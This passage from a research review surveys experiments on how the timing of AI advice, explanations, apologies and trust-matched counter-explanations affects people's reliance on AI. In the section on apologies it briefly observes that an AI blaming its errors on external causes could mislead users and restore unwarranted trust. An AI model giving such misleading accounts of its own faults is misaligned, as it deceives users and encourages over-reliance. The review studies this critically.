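The best evidence for answering first comes from medicine. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed patients. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the patient's information, and least accurate without advice. Those who diagnosed first were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. They had also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning.

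The effort people put into their first answer may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Answering first is useful if it makes people examine the case carefully, but much less useful if they make a quick guess and then defend it. Having to think aloud may have discouraged guessing. No experiment has yet varied the effort people put into the first answer while keeping everything else the same.

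Chatbots complicate the question because they can read the user's answer before giving their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model, with 70 American clinicians working on written cases. The chatbot gave its analysis before the clinician's in one group and after it in the other, and in both groups it then compared the two analyses. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, against 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

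The AI's answers were more similar to the clinicians' when the clinicians went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases if the clinician had answered first, and in 3% if the AI had. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the clinician, which would mean that clinicians who went first formed their own opinion but did not get an independent second one. Software could avoid this by having the AI generate its list before it receives the clinician's answer.

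### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Changing when users see the AI's advice often leads them to make fewer mistakes when the AI is right but more when it is wrong, or the reverse. The AI's accuracy determines how often each situation arises. In the last face-matching experiment, when the AI was right, people made a mistake on 6.0% of pairs if they saw its verdict immediately and on 4.3% if they answered first. When it was wrong, they made a mistake on 28% of pairs if they saw the verdict immediately and on 38% if they answered first.

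Now suppose that people went on responding to right and wrong verdicts in the same way, but the AI became better or worse. This is only an illustration, because real users would probably adjust to a different AI. In 1,000 decisions, they would make about this many mistakes:

| AI accuracy | Immediate advice | First answer, then advice if it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45 with the AI right + 71 with it wrong = 116 | 33 + 94 = 127 |
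| 92.5%, as in the experiment | 56 + 21 = 77 | 40 + 28 = 68 |
| 99% | 60 + 3 = 63 | 43 + 4 = 47 |

With these figures, asking users to answer first improves their overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time. Below that, the harm from following more of its wrong advice outweighs the benefit of following more of its correct advice.

Where a first answer has the more familiar effect, helping people resist wrong advice but making them reject more correct advice, it pays off only with a less accurate AI. The break-even point is:

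Break-even AI accuracy = gain when the AI is wrong ÷ (gain when the AI is wrong + loss when the AI is right)

When radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice, their accuracy was 4 points higher if the AI was wrong and 2 points lower if it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than 67% of the time (4 ÷ 6). The rough figures from the meal experiment, a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5, give a break-even accuracy of 79%. The AI in that experiment was right 75% of the time, close to break-even, so a large fall in over-reliance made almost no difference to total accuracy.

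Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism matters more than speed. Their last experiment gives little support for this, since people agreed with more of the AI's wrong verdicts after answering first. The mistakes that matter at a border are accepting an impostor and stopping an honest traveller. An officer can make either mistake by following the AI or by overruling it, so a lower rate of over-reliance does not necessarily mean that fewer impostors get through.

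### When the measurement changes the behaviour

Most researchers also use a first answer to measure reliance, because they cannot calculate the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR without one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that other experiments show the advice immediately, and that it is not entirely clear how this choice affects decisions. If answering first changes how people use advice, the levels of reliance reported in most of the literature may not apply to tools that show their advice immediately.

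Comparisons between groups are safer because everyone in the experiment has answered first, but the results may not hold for people who don't answer first. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, explanations were associated with higher trust when people answered first and slightly lower trust when they didn't. Two laboratories could therefore report opposite effects of the same explanation if only one had people answer first.

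The same problem could affect research on early and late errors. People who have just given their own answer may be more likely to notice when the AI disagrees with it, and errors affect reliance only if people notice them. An experiment that always asks for a first answer might therefore find a larger order effect than ordinary use would produce. It might also find a smaller one, if people defend their own answers so firmly that the AI's record hardly matters.

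Researchers can measure the influence of advice without asking for a first answer. Buçinca and colleagues had some people answer the same questions with no AI, which showed how much accuracy fell when the advice was wrong. This comparison measures the effect on a group but cannot identify which individuals changed their minds. A study could combine the two methods by asking for a first answer on a random selection of cases and comparing final answers between those cases and the rest. Any difference would show how much giving a first answer changed people's final decisions, provided that being asked on some cases did not alter how they approached the others.

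## Do explanations and other interventions work better before use or after an error?

Designers can choose when to explain a system, warn users about it or apologise for it. No experiment has directly compared the same intervention before first use and after an error. The closest evidence suggests that explanations have less influence on firmly held opinions, and that much of the trust people regain after an error would have returned without an intervention. The most promising results come from giving explanations only when a user's trust is unusually low or high.

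Designers can give people realistic expectations of a system before they first use it, when no run of good or bad results has yet shaped their opinion. But designers have to guess which faults users will meet. The Berlin engineering students learned to guard only against the kind of fault they had practised with.

After an error, a designer can explain what went wrong, which helps users judge whether the error is likely to happen again. But a persuasive explanation could also restore trust that the system doesn't deserve. An intervention can adapt to the user's current trust, encouraging people who trust the system too little and slowing down those who trust it too much, if the software can distinguish between them.

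### When users already have an opinion

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested how explanations affect people's existing beliefs about the task, such as what makes an apartment expensive, not their beliefs about how reliable the AI was.

In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game in which they decided whether to lend money to strangers who might not repay it. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone and twenty with predictions from a machine learning model, then judged the first ten borrowers again without the model. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction. Nobody learned whether the borrowers had repaid until the end.

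At first, participants gave the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the model's predictions. Explanations reduced that weight by 45% while they were on the screen, but participants returned to their earlier weighting once the explanations were removed. Explanations that supported an existing belief had a more lasting effect. Participants already suspected that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, and the explanations increased the weight they gave to competitiveness by 149%, even after the model was removed.

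This made their decisions worse:

| What people saw | Accuracy before using the model | Accuracy with the model | Accuracy after losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw no explanations. The explanations had drawn their attention to competitiveness, a trait they already distrusted, and they gave it more weight than the model did.

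In the second study, 153 German property professionals estimated how much an apartment's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or subtracted from its price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments and gave their estimates again. Those who had seen a model's prices with explanations changed their estimates by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who had seen only the prices.

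Bauer and colleagues then calculated how closely the professionals' final beliefs followed the explanations. In the table, 0 would mean the explanation had no influence, and higher numbers mean more influence. An explanation counts as agreeing with a belief if both implied that the feature raised the price, or both that it lowered it.

| Confidence in the original belief | Influence of an explanation that disagreed | Influence of an explanation that agreed |
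|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that agreed with people's beliefs had the same influence whether or not people had been confident in those beliefs. Confidence seems to have mattered mainly when the explanation disagreed. The difference in influence between agreeing and disagreeing explanations was statistically significant only for confident beliefs, but there is weaker evidence that confidence increased this difference (p = .11, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors).

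Bauer and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, because someone following Bayes' rule would not give an explanation more weight just because it matched their existing beliefs. That is true if the person assumes the explanation is reliable. A professional who isn't sure the model describes the market accurately could reasonably treat a surprising explanation as a sign that it doesn't.

Whichever interpretation is right, the results give designers a reason to explain a system before users become sure of their own opinions. They do not show that doing so works better, since everyone stated their beliefs before seeing any explanations. Early explanations also carry a risk, because newcomers may learn a system's mistakes along with its insights. The professionals saw explanations only for prices in Frankfurt and Cologne, but they applied some of their new beliefs to Chemnitz, a very different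 market. For an apartment in a Chemnitz district where few people voted Green, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 on average, against €5,141 among those who had seen only the model's prices.

### Would trust have recovered anyway?

Trust often recovers by itself when a system performs well again, as the experiments on early and late errors showed. To show that an explanation or apology repaired trust, researchers therefore need a comparison group that saw the same error but received neither.

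*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) had no such group. Its 68 participants saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Each participant got one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give the model feedback and control it. After every answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model.

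Trust dropped immediately after the error, then rose quickly at first and more slowly later. Trust took much longer to recover than ratings of the answers' reliability did. The study found no difference among the three aids in how well trust recovered. They may all have worked equally well, or none may have worked. With only about 23 people per aid, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

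Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage trust, and some participants did express lasting distrust. But average trust was recovering, and no participants saw the error later in the session, so the experiment cannot show that the error's early timing caused the lasting distrust.

The experiment in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) did include an untreated group. In July 2025, 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds went through three rounds of fictional financial advice, about half with an AI adviser and the rest with a human one. The advice was good in the first round. In the second, two-thirds of participants learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation that attributed the loss to causes such as a fall in biotech shares and recommended spreading investments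 more widely.

Han and Ko conclude that the explanations helped trust recover. Their statistical test found that trust followed a different path over the three rounds with an explanation than without one (p < .001). In a later conference abstract, apparently about the same experiment, Han and Ko (2026) report that explanations restored 79% to 92% of the damage across trust, satisfaction and reliance. The average trust ratings, on a seven-point scale, give a different impression:

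| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

By the third round, people who had received no explanation trusted their adviser almost exactly as much as people who had received one. Trust in both groups had risen above its starting level, so even a full recovery would not have shown that the explanation caused it.

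Since the two groups were nearly level in the first and third rounds, the significant result must come mainly from the second. The explanation may have softened the initial fall in trust, but only if participants read it before rating their trust in that round. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that people given explanations ended up with more trust. It also measured how much people intended to rely on the adviser, not how much they actually did.

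An experiment with a language model offers better support for acting after an error. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Early attempts tended to work better than late ones, although Klein and colleagues put more emphasis on whether the assistant communicated the mistake at all. People may have needed the message more in this task than in the financial one, because a builder who doesn't know that an instruction was wrong cannot easily correct the car.

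### Who should take the blame?

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 research paper, describes two experiments that compared ways for an adviser to respond to its own error. Participants estimated either people's weight or their attractiveness, with advice from an AI or a human expert. After some accurate advice, the adviser made a large error. It then did nothing, apologised without giving a cause, apologised and blamed its own limitations, or apologised and blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had been given.

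A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or people's confidence in its advice. When advisers apologised, the weight of advice still fell more for the AI than for the human expert (0.45 against 0.34). In the weight task, people returned to the AI's advice more readily if it attributed its error to an external cause than if it attributed the error to itself. In the attractiveness task, giving a cause made no significant difference to reliance.

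People may forgive an error with an external cause because they think a human expert can learn from a mistake but a program's abilities are fixed. The two explanations offered for the AI's error are hard to separate, though, since a tool may be unable to handle certain images because it never received similar ones. The summary gives no sample sizes, so readers can't judge how precise the results are.

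Blaming an external cause may also be misleading. If the fault is in the system and will recur, an apology that persuades people to use the system again could increase over-reliance.

Explanations after an error may encourage people to keep using a system, even when they restore trust no better than apologies. Researchers at TU Dortmund had 261 people use conversational agents with a simulated failure. Some agents responded in a human way, with apologies or follow-up questions, while others explained the output or showed how a different input would have changed it. Trust recovered similarly with both approaches, but significantly more people continued using the agents that gave explanations.

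In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from a chatbot that had shown bias, invented something or got a fact wrong. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine or empathetic ones, though the preference varied with the person and the type of mistake. But the study measured which response people preferred, and they may prefer an explanation that does nothing to improve their next decision.

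No wording is likely to make up for repeated failures. The World Economic Forum (2023) described an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that apologised, denied its mistakes, explained them or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored trust. The remaining distrust may be reasonable, since three mistakes are good evidence that a robot is unreliable.

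### Explanations matched to trust

Software can respond to the user's current level of trust instead of waiting for an error. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this method, which they first described in February 2025. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

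That rating decided what they saw on the next problem:

- At 4 or below, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer.
- From 5 to 8, it gave only its answer and confidence.
- At 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the explanations in advance. A first experiment without them showed why they might help. Doctors diagnosing fictitious patients accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. These figures and the results below cover only cases where the doctor and the AI had first disagreed.

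The researchers tested each kind of explanation with doctors and with laypeople answering school science questions. For the science questions, the AI either stated its confidence accurately or overstated it.

| User's trust | What the AI added | Effect on the targeted error | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | Rose by 10% to 19% |
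| High | Reasons its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

Accuracy also rose, so people seem to have made better choices about which advice to follow rather than just accepting or rejecting more of it. In a further test, matching the kind of explanation to people's level of trust worked better overall than using only one kind.

A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, which fits the earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that making people wait can help. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking made little difference, apparently because a delay gave people who doubted the AI no reason to reconsider.

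The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Sixty people answered the science questions, half with explanations matched to their trust and half without:

| Measure, when the user and the model first disagreed | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
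| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The questions had only two possible answers, so these figures can be converted directly to RAIR and RSR, the measures from the start of the report. RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.56 at low trust, and RSR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at high trust.

### Is it the timing that helps?

Srinivasan and Thomason also gave some people the same explanations on every problem, regardless of how much they trusted the AI. This generally helped less and sometimes did harm. With the accurately confident AI, people who always saw supporting arguments rejected more correct advice when their trust was low than people who never saw any. The researchers suspect that these people had seen so many convincing arguments for wrong answers that they stopped believing the arguments.

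This is the best available evidence that the timing of an explanation matters, but the groups also differed in how many explanations they saw, and people may pay more attention to explanations when they are rare. Giving a third group equally few explanations at random moments would separate the effect of timing from the effect of rarity.

The comparison is also weak because researchers randomly assigned people to groups but could not randomly assign low trust. An explanation that helps someone on one problem may raise their trust for the next, removing them from the low-trust results. The low-trust moments in the two groups may therefore come from different kinds of people. Measuring accuracy across all disagreements avoids this problem, and that accuracy also improved in nearly every setting, though by less.

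Using the method outside the laboratory would be harder. Participants learned the correct answer and reported their trust after every problem, which few real users would do. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the session record, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high.

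High trust is sometimes justified. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, while laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time, so users had good reason to question its advice. But if an AI were right 99% of the time, regularly listing reasons to doubt it could do more harm than good. They suggest that future versions compare the user's trust with how much better the AI is than the user.

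In principle, the method could counteract order effects. After an early run of errors lowered trust, the AI would justify its next answers, and after a long run of successes, it would give reasons to doubt them. The experiments did not test this, because they did not compare the same errors in different positions.

### Two interventions in opposite orders

No published experiment appears to have tested the same two interventions in both orders, such as training and feedback, or a warning about over-reliance and a warning about algorithm aversion.

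The LEGO experiment varied the timing of repair, so it can show whether an assistant should address a mistake sooner or later, but not whether the repair would work better before or after another kind of help.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), everyone first received plain AI advice, then advice with an added aid. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people distinguished correct from incorrect advice, while detailed reasoning and feedback from other people left reliance fairly stable. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since people with the other aids had practised too. But nobody saw the confidence display from the start, so the experiment can't show whether it works better after people have used the AI without it.

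Some of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants received both supporting explanations and counter-explanations in one session. Their level of trust determined which came first, so those who received supporting explanations first had lost trust early. Comparing them with participants who received counter-explanations first would mix the effect of the order with the effects of the differences between participants that determined it.
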